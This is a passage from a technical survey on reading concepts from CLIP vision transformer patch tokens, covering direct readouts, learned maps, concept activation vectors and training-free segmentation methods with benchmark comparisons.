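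Some researchers read only the CLS token. Lioubashevski, Schlank and colleagues (2024) do so in *Looking Beyond the Top-1* because it is the only token that a classifier projects during training. Gao, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) do the same in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers* to find the layer at which the correct class first appears. Reading only the CLS token is safer, but it gives one score per layer and no spatial map.

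### The same readout as a direction in the residual stream

If only one concept matters, moving the projection to the text side avoids projecting every patch into the joint space. This gives a single vector with 768 entries to compare directly with the patch tokens.

For a token $z$ with $D$ entries, layer normalisation computes

$$\mathrm{LN}(z) = \gamma \odot \frac{Cz}{\sigma(z)} + \beta, \qquad C = I - \tfrac{1}{D}\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^\top$$

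The centring matrix $C$ subtracts the token's mean from each of its entries. $\sigma(z)$ is the standard deviation of the entries, $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are the learned scale and shift, and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. (Real code adds a tiny constant inside $\sigma$ to prevent division by zero.) The dot product of $t$ with the projected patch is then

$$\langle t, P\,\mathrm{LN}(z)\rangle = \frac{\langle P^\top t,\ \gamma \odot Cz\rangle}{\sigma(z)} + \langle P^\top t, \beta\rangle = \frac{\langle v_t, z\rangle}{\sigma(z)} + \langle P^\top t, \beta\rangle$$

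where

$$v_t = C(\gamma \odot P^\top t)$$

The derivation only moves each operation across the dot product: $P$ becomes its transpose, while $\gamma$ and $C$ stay as they are because both are symmetric. The vector $v_t$ is the concept vector for "dog" in the residual stream. (The subscript distinguishes it from CLIP's image vector $v$.)

The last term is the same for every patch, so it shifts the whole "dog" map up or down without changing its pattern. But it differs between "dog" and "grass", so it has to be included to label a patch.

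Dividing by $\sigma(z)$ removes the effect of the token's size. The entries of $v_t$ sum to zero, so $\langle v_t, z\rangle = \langle v_t, Cz\rangle$, and the length of $Cz$ is $\sqrt{D}\,\sigma(z)$. Therefore

$$\frac{\langle v_t, z\rangle}{\sigma(z)} = \sqrt{D}\,\lVert v_t\rVert \cos(v_t, Cz)$$

An outlier token with ten times the usual norm can score high on the "dog" map only because of its direction, not because of its norm.

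Cosine similarity in the joint space requires a further division by the length of $P\,\mathrm{LN}(z)$, which varies from patch to patch. This division can change the ranking of patches for a given concept, but it doesn't change the ranking of concepts within a patch, because they all share the same divisor.

A small case shows the difference. Take tokens with three entries, a joint space with two, $\gamma = 1$ and $\beta = 0$, and let

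$$P = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 1 \\ 0 & 1 & -1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad t = (1, 0)$$

Then $P^\top t = (1, 0, 1)$. Subtracting its mean, 2/3, gives $v_t = (1/3, -2/3, 1/3)$. The second entry is negative even though $P^\top t$ has a zero there, because a large second entry in a token raises the token's mean, and centring then lowers the other two entries.

| Patch token | $\langle v_t, z\rangle$ | $\sigma(z)$ | Score before cosine normalisation | Cosine similarity |
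|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 0, 0) | 1 | 1.41 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| (0, 3, 0) | −2 | 1.41 | −1.41 | −0.55 |
| (3, 0, 3) | 2 | 1.41 | 1.41 | 0.55 |

Both measures rank the second patch last, but the unnormalised score is highest for the third patch and the cosine is highest for the first. After centring, the third patch points exactly along $v_t$, which gives it the highest unnormalised score any token can get here. However, most of the length of its projection, $(1.41, -2.12)$, lies in the second coordinate, which contributes nothing to this concept. The first patch projects to $(0.71, 0)$, which is shorter but points exactly along $t$. The unnormalised score measures how much of the concept a patch contains, while the cosine measures how far the concept dominates the patch's projection, so maps made with the two measures can look different.

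### Why early layers give poor readings

Nothing in the formula for $v_t$ depends on the layer. Since every block adds its output to the same residual stream, we can write $u_i^k$ for everything that layer $k$ adds to patch $i$ and split the final dot product:

$$\langle v_t, z_i^{12}\rangle = \langle v_t, z_i^{l}\rangle + \sum_{k=l+1}^{12} \langle v_t, u_i^k\rangle$$

Apart from the division by $\sigma$, the direct readout at layer $l$ keeps the first term and drops the sum. If later layers only added more dog content in the same direction, an early map would be a fainter version of the late one.

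But later layers also change the encoder's representation. Suppose that after layer 4 a direction $f$, perpendicular to $v_t$, represents fur, and that the MLP in layer 9 adds $v_t$ wherever $f$ is present. A furry patch then scores zero at layer 4, even though the information that will produce "dog" is already there. The opposite error can also occur if a component along $v_t$ at layer 4 represents something else and layer 7 removes it. *PatchLens* warns of both errors in language models, where later layers may overwrite the top-ranked word at layer 10, and information that the model uses may never appear as a top-ranked word.

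This matters more in some models than in others. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports that the logit lens gave nothing interpretable before layer 21 of the language model GPT-Neo-2.7B. The paper attributes this to representational drift, meaning that different layers may represent the same feature differently.

Takatsuki, Joseph and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding Vision Transformers*, took a generator that draws images from CLIP's image vectors and gave it intermediate states of the 48-layer CLIP ViT-bigG/14 instead. The generated images began to resemble the input only around layer 30. With text encoders, the same technique produces meaningful images from layer 0. Takatsuki and colleagues looked at eight photographs, so the result is only a rough guide to when the whole-image readout starts to work. They left image tokens to future work, so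 the result doesn't show whether the readout works on patches.

If the same proportion held for the 12-layer ViT-B/16, readings would become usable at about layer 7 or 8. From layer 10 on, the similarity of that model's patch features no longer separates categories well. The layers in between might suit a direct readout best, but the estimate of layer 7 or 8 comes from a few pictures and a different model. Drift can't affect the final layer, but patch scores there are usually lower for the object than for the background.

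### Learning a map for each layer

A learned map replaces the encoder's own projection with one fitted to layer $l$. It requires $N$ pairs, each with a layer-$l$ vector $z_n$ and a target $y_n$ in the joint space. Ridge regression then chooses a matrix $W_l$ and an offset $b_l$ to minimise

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \lVert W_l z_n + b_l - y_n \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert W_l \rVert_F^2$$

The second term is $\lambda$ times the sum of the squared entries of $W_l$. It discourages large weights, which matters because the map has 393,728 parameters in ViT-B/16 and many entries of $z$ rise and fall together. The solution has a closed form,

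$$W_l = \Sigma_{yz}(\Sigma_{zz} + \lambda I)^{-1}$$

where $\Sigma_{zz}$ is the covariance matrix of the layer-$l$ vectors and $\Sigma_{yz}$ is their covariance with the targets. Scoring a patch again comes down to one direction, since $\langle t, W_l z + b_l\rangle = \langle W_l^\top t, z\rangle$ plus a constant. So $W_l^\top t$ replaces $v_t$, and every layer gets its own version. The tuned lens uses a learned map per layer in language models, and *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* reports readable predictions from GPT-Neo layers where the logit lens failed.

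Choosing the targets is hard because CLIP provides one reliable joint-space vector per image and none per patch. The easiest approach is to run many unlabelled images through the encoder and pair each final image vector with either the layer-$l$ CLS token or the average of the layer-$l$ patch tokens. Either way, the user fits the map on whole images and then applies it to single patches.

That step can fail even when the fit is perfect. In a simple example, each token has two entries, one for dog content and one for lawn content. Every dog photograph in the training set is half dog and half lawn, so its average token is $(0.5, 0.5)$ and its target "dog" score is 1. Every other photograph has an average token of $(0, 0)$ and a target of 0. Any weights that sum to 2 fit this data, and ridge regression with a small $\lambda$ gives $(1, 1)$ because those weights have the smallest sum of squares.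 The image scores are all correct, but a pure dog patch $(1, 0)$ and a pure lawn patch $(0, 1)$ both score 1, so the heatmap doesn't distinguish the dog from the lawn. Adding photographs of empty lawns would fix this example, and a varied training set makes such ties rarer.

A map fitted on CLS tokens may also have to extrapolate when it is applied to patch tokens. In the vision transformers that Marouani and colleagues examined, the CLS token and the patch tokens pointed in nearly unrelated directions after normalisation, and the same may be true in CLIP. Another option is to pair each patch token with its own projection after layer 12, which gives 196 pairs per image. However, a perfect fit would reproduce layer 12's patch scores, including their tendency to favour the background.

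### Text-to-Concept and the way back

Most published maps into CLIP's space start from whole-image features of other networks. Moayeri, Rezaei and colleagues (2023), in *Text-To-Concept (and Back) via Cross-Model Alignment*, passed ImageNet training images through both CLIP ViT-B/16 and an encoder trained without text. They used ordinary least squares to fit a linear map, with an offset, from the other encoder's features to CLIP's. The mapped features could then be compared with CLIP's text vectors.

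The maps worked surprisingly well. For "red food", the best-matching ImageNet classes included American lobster, and within that class the uncooked lobsters matched least. Encoders with about 25 million parameters, trained only on ImageNet, became zero-shot classifiers that sometimes beat CLIP, particularly at recognising colours. On RIVAL10, a dataset with labelled attributes, similarity to the text predicted the attributes with an AUC of 0.8. So networks trained very differently can hold much the same information, and a linear map can translate between them. However, the experiments used each encoder's whole-image features, so they don't show that a map fitted this way would label individual patches correctly.

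Moayeri and colleagues also mention the reverse, mapping the text vector from CLIP's space into the other encoder's space. This worked less well, they suspect because CLIP's space has fewer dimensions than those of most encoders they studied. The same limit would apply inside CLIP ViT-B/16, where the outputs of a linear map from the joint space can span at most 512 of the residual stream's 768 dimensions.

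Mapping tokens to the joint space and mapping the joint space to tokens also differ for a reason unrelated to dimensions. Suppose one entry of a token rises with both dog content and bright light, and another rises only with bright light. A map from tokens to the joint space can learn the weights $(1, -1)$, which cancel the light. A map from the joint space to tokens predicts how a token changes on average as dog content increases, which is $(1, 0)$ because dogs don't affect the second entry. A brightly lit patch of lawn without a dog, $(1, 1)$, then scores 0 with the first set of weights and 1 with the second. Mapping patch tokens to the joint space therefore seems better for locating a concept.

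Explanations sometimes require mapping a vision model's features to CLIP's space and back. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026) fits both maps by least squares and includes a sanity check on their quality. The method erases concepts from a model's features to test whether the prediction changes. It also addresses the modality gap, the separation of image and text vectors into different cones in CLIP's joint space, by subtracting the mean image vector from image vectors and the mean text vector from text vectors. In a patch map based on dot products, subtracting the mean text vector removes each patch's score for an average phrase, so a patch that resembles every text no longer stands out.

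Two related methods build on Text-to-Concept to explain a classifier's decisions in words. *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (2025) produces an image vector for the features behind a decision, maps it to CLIP's space and looks for the closest descriptions. *Zero-Shot Faithful Textual Explanations via Directional-Derivative Influence on Predictions* (2026) uses the similarity between the mapped feature and a text to derive a direction, then measures how that direction influences the prediction. This addresses a weakness of similarity alone, since a description can match a feature without affecting the classifier's decision.

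*Explaining CLIP Zero-shot Predictions Through Concepts* (2026) applies a learned linear transformation patch by patch. It uses a convolutional version of CLIP, ResNet-50, and takes the 7×7 grid of features just before the network pools them. It passes the features at each position through two of the pooling layer's own projections and then through a matrix with one column per concept. One test compares the spatial map for "a blue-gray body" on photographs of indigo buntings with the outline of the bird, and uses "a red face" as a concept that should not match. Because the features come from the end of the network, the method doesn't have to account for the later layers, which make readouts from earlier layers fail.

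### Training a classifier for one concept

Concept activation vectors (CAVs), which Kim and colleagues popularised in 2018, need no joint space. The user collects images that show the concept and images that don't, records their features at layer $l$, and trains a linear classifier to separate the two groups. With labels $c_n = 1$ for images that show the concept and $c_n = -1$ for the others, logistic regression minimises

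$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \log\!\big(1 + e^{-c_n(\langle w, z_n\rangle + b)}\big) + \lambda\lVert w\rVert^2$$

The weight vector $w$ is the concept vector. It points from the images without the concept towards the images with it. A patch's score is $\langle w, z_i^l\rangle$.

CLIP's text vectors also serve as classifier weights. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), which introduced CLIP, describes the text encoder as a network that generates the weights of a linear classifier from a description. Those weights apply to the final image vector, whereas a CAV supplies weights for an earlier layer but requires collecting examples.

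Text can take over the collecting. CLIP can score a large pool of unlabelled pictures against "a photo of a dog", and the highest and lowest scorers become the two groups. A finer language-guided version drops the yes-or-no labels and trains $w$ to predict each image's similarity to the text. If it does this with squared error and a ridge penalty, it is the learned map again. Minimising

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \big(\langle w, z_n\rangle + b - \langle t, y_n\rangle\big)^2 + \lambda \lVert w \rVert^2$$

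gives exactly $w = W_l^\top t$, because the ridge solution is linear in its targets. A language-guided CAV of this kind therefore adds nothing to a learned map fitted on the same images. It can only do better through a different loss or better-chosen images, and it inherits CLIP's mistakes: if CLIP scores lawns highly for "dog", lawns enter the positive group.

When there are few training examples, a good fit is weak evidence that a CAV represents the concept. In 768 dimensions, a linear classifier can separate up to 769 points in general position whatever their labels, so it would also perfectly separate 400 images with random labels. We can only tell whether the direction is related to dogs by testing it on images held out of training.

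Applying image labels to patches causes errors here too. If the dog covers 40 of the 196 patches and every patch in the photograph is labeled "dog", 80% of those labels are wrong. The classifier can still learn to detect dogs if the negative group contains many lawns without dogs, because "lawn" then no longer separates the groups. The choice of negatives therefore matters at least as much as the choice of positives.

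A direction can also separate images well without affecting the model's output. Vilas and colleagues trained a separate linear classifier for each token position and layer of their ViT-B/32, using ten images per class. In some inner layers, these classifiers identified the class more accurately than the direct readout did. But when the team removed tokens in the order of the classifiers' scores, that order did not significantly predict how much each token mattered to the model's decision. Vilas and colleagues conclude that such classifiers can pick up features that the model does not use. This is not a problem for a map that only has to locate the dog.

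| | Direct readout | Learned map | Concept activation vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data needed | None | Unlabelled images, once per layer | Images with and without the concept, for each concept and layer |
| Cost of a new concept | One text vector | One text vector | A new classifier |
| Layers served | Late layers | Any layer from which a linear map can recover the content | Any layer where the concept is linearly separable |
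| Main ways to fail | Earlier layers use a different basis; training never fitted the projection to patches | A fit on whole images may not hold for patches | The classifier may learn the concept's usual surroundings, or a feature the model ignores |

Concept vectors can also come from gradients, which give a different direction for each image, or from sparse autoencoders, which learn a dictionary of directions before anyone names them.

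### Early alignment in generative models

Recent work on generative vision-language models, which write text about a picture, seems to contradict the view that early layers are hard to interpret. In these models, an image encoder, often CLIP's, turns the picture into patch tokens, an adapter converts them to the width of a language model, and the language model processes them together with word tokens. Older studies, including *How Visual Representations Map to Language Feature Space in Multimodal LLMs* (2025), found a mismatch between the two kinds of token in the language model's early layers.

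Wybitul, Rando and colleagues (January 2026) reported the opposite for many concepts in *Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One*. For a word such as "Jupiter", they took the language model's activation at a given layer and subtracted the average activation for 100 other words. They then adjusted the pixels of a grey image until its patch activations at that layer pointed in the same direction. If GPT-5, which had no part in the adjustment, recognised Jupiter in the resulting image, the word's direction must have contained information about Jupiter's appearance.

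The tests covered over 100 concepts at seven layers of Gemma 3 4B. At layer 1, GPT-5 recognised more than half of the animals and activities, 70% of the seasons and 30% of the celebrations. These figures depend on a hint, because the question named the category, and guessing among the four seasons would get a quarter of them right. Without hints, only animals were reliably recognisable. However, a picture may be unrecognisable only because the search failed, so the results put a lower bound on how much alignment exists.

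Feucht, Krojer and colleagues (2026), in *Using OCR Heads to Verbalize Image Semantics*, support early alignment with a different method. They found the attention heads that four vision-language models use to read words printed in pictures. Forcing these heads to attend to a bird's wing made one model output "feathers". The team then added up the heads' value and output matrices,

$$L = \sum_{h} W_O^h W_V^h$$

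and multiplied image tokens by $L$ before applying the logit lens. The plain logit lens was noisy in the early and middle layers, but with $L$ the tokens gave sensible words from layer 0. Feucht and colleagues also used a pseudo-inverse of $L$ to swap concepts inside the image tokens. After one swap, the model described an ant as an iPod on a green stem, so the directions affect what the model writes.

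The gain in localisation was much smaller. On 512 COCO images, $L$ raised the mIoU of the logit-lens maps from 0.161 to 0.190 in Qwen3-VL-8B and from 0.223 to 0.249 in the 2B version. Feucht and colleagues suggest that outlier tokens may partly explain the low scores.

Other measurements from the same autumn still show a gap. *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales* (2026) examines a frozen language model that receives images through a trained adapter. The average image token and the average text token start out nearly perpendicular, but their cosine similarity rises to 0.46 by layer 12 and 0.91 at the final layer, 77. At the input, an image token's cosine similarity to its closest word embedding is 0.059, compared with 0.057 for random vectors. *Encoded but Unused* (2026) shows that the layer at which image tokens begin to decode to the right word varies by object. In one set of examples,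 tokens on a hat and a bowl do so in the earliest layers, while tokens on a plate do so only from the middle layers.

These findings are compatible because each method detects a different kind of match. Comparing averages mostly picks up what all image tokens share, which Wybitul and colleagues subtract. Comparing image tokens with word embeddings finds content only if both use the same directions, and $L$ changes the directions before the comparison. *LatentLens* (2026) gets a similar benefit by comparing image tokens with text states from inside the language model. For one token at layer 8 of a LLaMA3 model connected to CLIP, the best match from LatentLens was "controls are on the center console", while the logit lens gave fragments such as "nav". Failing to read a concept directly from a layer is therefore weak evidence that the layer lacks it.

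Early alignment doesn't make every newer model easy to interpret, either. *Logit Lens Supervision for Patch-Level Explanations in Vision-Language Models* (Esmaeilkhani and Latecki, 2026) reports that logit-lens heatmaps often work poorly in newer models such as Qwen2.5-VL. Fine-tuning with object bounding boxes improved the heatmaps. The training adds a loss that, for example, raises the probability of "cat" for patches inside a cat's box and lowers it for patches outside.

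These results don't show that text can be used to interpret CLIP's own early layers. "Layer 1" in Gemma is the first layer of the language model, so the image has already passed through the entire image encoder. When the encoder is CLIP, as in LLaVA-1.5, the adapter is a learned map from CLIP's patch features into the language model's space. Good readings after the adapter are therefore evidence only about CLIP's late layers and the adapter's training.

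CLIP also lacks a shared layer in which early alignment could arise. In Gemma, the same weights process image tokens and word tokens, which encourages compatible representations of a dog and the word "dog". CLIP's two encoders have separate weights, and only their outputs are compared. Reordering the 768 entries of the image encoder's residual stream, with matching changes to its weights in every layer, would change what each entry means but leave the image vectors and the text encoder exactly the same. So CLIP's loss does not encourage layer 6 of one encoder to match layer 6 of the other. *Left-Right Symmetry Breaking in CLIP-style Vision-Language Models Trained on Synthetic Spatial-Relation Data* (2026) reports a similar pattern in small models, where the image and text tokens for the same label match only up to a rotation until they are aligned at the output.

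The idea behind $L$ applies to CLIP better than the finding of early alignment does, because CLIP's last attention block also has value and output matrices, and training fitted them to patch tokens.

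## What changes when the last attention blocks are altered so that patches keep their own content?

Training fitted the last attention block's value and output matrices to patch tokens, so they might also map a single patch into the joint space. But the unmodified block mixes each patch with content from across the image.

Several methods therefore keep CLIP's weights frozen and change the mixing, in the last block or the last few. In one attention head, patch $i$ receives

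$$o_i = \sum_j A_{ij}\, v_j$$

where $v_j$ is patch $j$'s value vector, and unmodified CLIP computes the weight $A_{ij}$ from patch $i$'s query and patch $j$'s key. The methods differ in how they choose $A$, and in whether they add the residual connection and the MLP afterwards.

In *SCLIP*, Wang, Mei and Yuille (2023) plotted the last layer's attention from several points in the same picture and found that the maps looked very similar. In a photograph of a flamingo standing in water, CLIP recognised both but swapped their labels.

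In *Extract Free Dense Labels from CLIP*, Zhou, Loy and Dai (2021) first fine-tuned CLIP on outlined objects. The resulting network did well on the categories in its training data and poorly on all others, probably because fine-tuning broke the match between image features and text. After that, they kept CLIP's original weights unchanged.

### Using only a patch's own value

Their method, MaskCLIP, sets $A_{ii} = 1$ and every other weight to zero, so $o_i = v_i$. The reasoning comes from CLIP's convolutional version, whose last layer pools the image with attention and then applies a linear map $F$. Because the attention weights $a_j$ sum to one,

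$$F\Big(\sum_j a_j v_j\Big) = \sum_j a_j F(v_j)$$

The image vector is therefore an average of vectors $F(v_j)$, one per position, that already lie in the joint space. If the average matches "a dog on grass", some of these vectors plausibly match "dog". The argument is less exact for a vision transformer, because a residual connection, an MLP and a normalisation come between the sum and the joint space. MaskCLIP's transformer version adds the block's input back to the value output.

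On COCO-Stuff, Wang and colleagues report that MaskCLIP raises CLIP's mIoU from 5.7 to 16.7. It removes the last block's mixing but not the mixing in the 11 layers before it. It also labels each patch without regard to the others, so a patch of plain brown fur in the middle of a dog can come out as "sofa". To reduce this noise, Zhou, Loy and Dai average the class scores of patches with similar keys:

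$$\mathrm{score}'_i = \sum_j \cos(k_i, k_j)\,\mathrm{score}_j$$

Later methods moved this averaging into the attention block.

### Averaging over similar patches

CLIP Surgery, which Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) introduced in *A Closer Look at the Explainability of Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training*, compares value vectors with each other:

$$A_{ij} = \mathrm{softmax}_j(s\, v_i \cdot v_j)$$

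where $s$ is a scale factor. In ordinary attention, queries and keys come from different matrices, so a dog patch's query may match the lawn's keys best. With value-value attention, a dog patch gives most weight to itself and to patches with similar values, which usually show the dog too. The general name for this is self-self attention.

Li and colleagues apply it in layers 7 to 12 of ViT-B/16, on a second path beside the original one:

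$$Y^l = Y^{l-1} + \mathrm{VV}^l(Z^{l-1}), \qquad Y^6 = Z^6$$

$\mathrm{VV}^l$ is layer $l$'s attention block with value-value weights. Its input comes from the original path, so each block still receives the kind of tokens it was trained on. The second path has no MLPs, and its final state supplies the patch features.

An ablation on Pascal Context shows why the second path is necessary. It measures contrast, the mean score inside an object's outline minus the mean score outside it, after rescaling each map to run from 0 to 100. Unmodified CLIP gets −16.7, so the background scores higher than the object. Changing only the last block raises the contrast to 29.1, which is most of the total improvement. Changing several blocks without a second path gives −7.7, presumably because each altered block passes unfamiliar tokens to the next. Adding the second path raises the contrast to 32.3, and also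 dropping the MLPs raises it to 34.3. Without a subtraction applied to the finished scores, that last figure would be 31.2.

CLIP Surgery mostly corrects the reversal of object and background. But $Y^{12}$ still contains $Z^6$, the tokens from layer 6, which go straight to the final projection even though it wasn't trained on them.

*Grounding Everything* (Bousselham, Petersen and colleagues, 2023) describes GEM, which keeps the parallel path but also uses queries and keys. On Pascal VOC with a background category, query-query and key-key attention reached 43.8 and 43.9 mIoU, compared with 41.9 for value-value attention. So the benefit doesn't depend on computing attention from the values.

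A dot product grows with the length of both vectors, so a patch with a long value vector can attract attention from patches that it doesn't resemble. Suppose a dog patch has length 1. Another dog patch with length 1 and cosine similarity 0.9 scores 0.9, while a lawn patch with length 5 and similarity 0.3 scores 1.5. GEM prevents this by scaling each projected vector to length one. It then averages similar vectors and uses the averages to compute the weights:

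$$p_i' = \sum_j \mathrm{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{p_i \cdot p_j}{\tau}\right) p_j, \qquad o_i = \sum_j \mathrm{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{\bar p_i \cdot \bar p_j}{\tau}\right) v_j$$

Here $p_i$ is the scaled query, key or value, and $\bar p_i$ is $p_i'$ rescaled to length one. GEM does this separately for queries, keys and values, then combines the three outputs. The GEM paper's formula divides their sum by two, but *VideoGEM* (2025), which extends the method to video, calls this step an average.

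Repeating the averaging merges patches into fewer, larger groups. Two rounds worked best on VOC, which has few categories per image, and one round worked best on Pascal Context, which has more. GEM's main results are 46.2 mIoU on VOC and 32.6 on Pascal Context, against 41.2 and 30.5 for CLIP Surgery. The 46.2 matches the test with two rounds, although Bousselham and colleagues say they fixed the number of rounds at one, which gave 45.5.

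GEM can't correct errors that come from the text side. For "human body", it highlighted both a person and the body of a car.

SCLIP changes only the last block and adds two kinds of self-self attention:

$$A_{ij} = \mathrm{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{q_i \cdot q_j}{\sqrt{64}}\right) + \mathrm{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{k_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{64}}\right)$$

The residual connection and MLP remain. Each patch's attention weights now sum to two, so the attention output counts for twice as much relative to the residual stream. Wang and colleagues found that random matrices worked nearly as well as CLIP's query and key matrices. Apparently, the tokens entering the block are already similar within an object, and almost any projection preserves enough of that similarity to group them.

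All of these methods still use softmax, which gives every patch some weight. Suppose the dog covers 40 of 196 patches, and a dog patch scores every other dog patch higher than the lawn by $\Delta$. The share of its attention that stays on the dog is

$$\frac{40\,e^{\Delta}}{40\,e^{\Delta} + 156}$$

This is 41% for $\Delta = 1$ and 84% for $\Delta = 3$, so even with the larger lead, 16% of what the patch receives comes from the lawn.

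*Sparse Attention for Dense Open-Vocabulary Prediction in CLIP* (Zohra, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) replaces softmax with entmax, which sets low weights to exactly zero. The most extreme version subtracts a threshold from each score and sets negative results to zero. For scores of 1.0, 0.8 and 0.1, it gives weights of 0.6, 0.4 and 0, while softmax gives 0.45, 0.37 and 0.18. In the last block of ViT-B/16, entmax raised the VOC score of query-query attention from 33.2 to 42.6 mIoU but lowered that of value-value attention from 45.3 to 42.5. Value-value attention already concentrated on the right patches, so the threshold removed useful weight.

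### Dropping the residual connection and the MLP

ClearCLIP uses query-query attention in the last block and discards the block's residual connection and MLP:

$$r_i = P\,\mathrm{LN}\!\left(W_O \sum_j \mathrm{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{q_i \cdot q_j}{\sqrt{64}}\right) v_j\right)$$

The output matrix $W_O$ acts on the concatenated outputs of all heads. Liu and colleagues showed why the discarded parts matter by testing the ordinary last block. They projected its state at several points into the joint space and tried to name the objects inside hand-drawn boxes on COCO images.

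| State in the last block | ViT-B/16, boxes named correctly | ViT-L/14, boxes named correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Input | 5.2% | 0.9% |
| Attention output alone | 35.7% | 37.9% |
| Attention output plus residual | 15.1% | 9.9% |
| MLP output alone | 0.4% | 3.2% |
| Final output | 11.3% | 8.7% |

The attention output is far easier to match to the correct text label than the input, and adding the input back more than halves the accuracy. Most of the accuracy loss occurs before the MLP. The residual connection sends layer 11's tokens to $P$ without passing them through the value and output matrices, which amounts to adding a direct readout of layer 11. If those tokens have larger norms than the attention output, they dominate the sum.

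This seems to conflict with LHT-CLIP, which improves segmentation by strengthening the residual stream in layers 10 and 11. But the local content added in those layers still passes through the last block's value and output matrices. The last block's own residual connection bypasses those matrices, so the local content it carries makes the patch harder to match with text.

The test also complicates the usual explanation for CLIP's poor maps, which is that attention mixes unrelated regions. Ordinary attention does this and still named 35.7% of boxes, while the last block's values alone, without any mixing, named only 8.4%. So mixing can't be the only problem, and some averaging evidently helps with naming. But good outlines require averaging over the right patches. In a segmentation test by Liu and colleagues, values alone averaged 26.3 mIoU over five datasets, and query-query attention raised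 that to 37.5.

Dropping the residual connection matters even more in the larger model, ViT-L/14. When Zohra and colleagues replaced ordinary attention with query-query attention in its last block but kept the residual connection and MLP, VOC segmentation stayed at about 6 mIoU. In ViT-B/16, the same change raised the score from 13.4 to 33.2.

ClearCLIP does not correct errors that arise before the last block. Outlier tokens still enter its weighted sums, and its attention does not account for where patches lie in the image.

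### Preferring neighbours and borrowing earlier attention

Patches next to each other usually show the same thing. NACLIP uses this by adding a bonus for nearby patches to key-key attention:

$$A_{ij} = \mathrm{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{k_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{64}} + \exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert p_i - p_j\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)\right)$$

Here $p_i$ is the patch's position on the grid, and $\sigma$ sets the width of the neighbourhood. The bonus is at most 1, so it multiplies a neighbour's weight relative to a distant patch by at most $e \approx 2.7$. A very similar patch across the image can still get more weight than a neighbour. NACLIP also drops the last residual connection and MLP.

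The bonus suppresses isolated wrong labels, but it also applies across the edges of objects. Mahatha, Dolz and Desrosiers (2025) point out in *NERVE* that it uses a round neighbourhood of fixed size. For a leash lying across the lawn, most of that neighbourhood is grass. Huang, Ai and Jiao (2025), in *Structure-Aware Feature Rectification with Region Adjacency Graphs*, adjust the bonus according to differences in colour and texture.

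ResCLIP changes where the attention comes from. It mixes the last block's self-self attention with the average ordinary attention from a set $M$ of middle layers:

$$A = (1-\lambda)\,A_{\text{last}} + \frac{\lambda}{|M|}\sum_{l \in M} A^l$$

CLIP's ability to tell patches apart declines steeply after the middle layers, so attention from those layers better indicates which patches belong together. ResCLIP also uses a preliminary segmentation to adjust the attention weights. But the value vectors still come from the last block, and any errors in them remain.

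### How much each change helps

The usual comparison averages mIoU over five datasets: VOC20 (20 categories), Context59 (59), COCO-Stuff (171), Cityscapes (19) and ADE20K (150). The comparison includes no separate background category for any of them. The methods from MaskCLIP to SC-CLIP date from 2022 to 2025.

| Method | ViT-B/16 | ViT-L/14 |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP, unmodified | 12.6 | 5.4 |
| MaskCLIP | 28.0 | 13.7 |
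| CLIP Surgery | 36.7 | – |
| SCLIP | 37.1 | 23.6 |
| ClearCLIP | 37.5 | 34.5 |
| NACLIP | 38.2 | – |
| ResCLIP | 40.3 | 39.1 |
| SC-CLIP | 42.4 | 43.8 |
| TraceCLIP (2026) | 39.8 | 39.0 |
| OV-Stitcher (2026), with help from other networks | 48.6 | 49.7 |

The figures for CLIP Surgery come from Huang and colleagues, and those for ResCLIP, SC-CLIP and OV-Stitcher come from *OV-Stitcher* (Moon, Oh and Ro, 2026). The rest come from Liu and colleagues, whose TraceCLIP combines query-query attention with the patches' contributions to the CLS token. TraceCLIP scores highest in their own comparison, which omits ResCLIP and SC-CLIP. Among the methods in the table that don't use another network, SC-CLIP has the highest score. It corrects outlier tokens and also uses features from earlier layers.

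Small differences in the table mean little, because the evaluations differ in image size, prompts and other details. MaskCLIP averages 28.0 in the figures that Liu and colleagues use and 31.0 in those of Moon and colleagues, mainly because its score on Cityscapes, a set of street scenes, is 12.6 in the first and 24.9 in the second. Cityscapes also accounts for NACLIP's lead over ClearCLIP. NACLIP scores 5.5 points higher there, but ClearCLIP averages slightly higher on the other four datasets, at 39.4 compared with 38.9.

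The large gains are more reliable. Using just the values more than doubles CLIP's score, and averaging over similar patches adds about 9 points in ViT-B/16. In ViT-L/14, SCLIP reaches only 23.6, while ClearCLIP, which removes the residual connection and MLP, reaches 34.5. The two methods differ in other ways, but the gap is consistent with the tests of the last block.

Most of these scores come from running CLIP on overlapping crops and averaging the results, not from a single 14×14 heatmap. Liu and colleagues, for example, use 448-pixel crops, which give 28×28 patches each in ViT-B/16. Each pixel then takes the category with the highest score, so a good mIoU shows that a method names patches well relative to the listed categories, but it is weaker evidence about the quality of a heatmap for one word.

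### Help from DINO and SAM

The highest scores come from methods that let another network decide which patches belong together. ProxyCLIP takes patch features $f_i$ from DINO, the predecessor of DINOv2, and uses their similarities as attention weights. In the version that Lee, Seong and colleagues (2026) write out in *Looking Beyond the Window*, the score for a pair of patches is

$$S_{ij} = \gamma\,(f_i \cdot f_j - \beta\,\bar{s})$$

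where $\bar{s}$ is the average similarity over all pairs, and $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are fixed settings. Pairs with a negative score get no weight, and a softmax over the rest gives $A_{ij}$. CLIP supplies only the value vectors that ProxyCLIP averages. Lee and colleagues extend the attention across crops, since neighbouring crops often label the same object differently.

ProxyCLIP averages 40.8 with ViT-B/16 and 41.8 with ViT-L/14 on the five datasets. With DINO's grouping, the larger CLIP no longer does worse than the smaller one. This suggests that the larger model's value vectors hold good information about what things are, and that its own patch similarities are the weakness.

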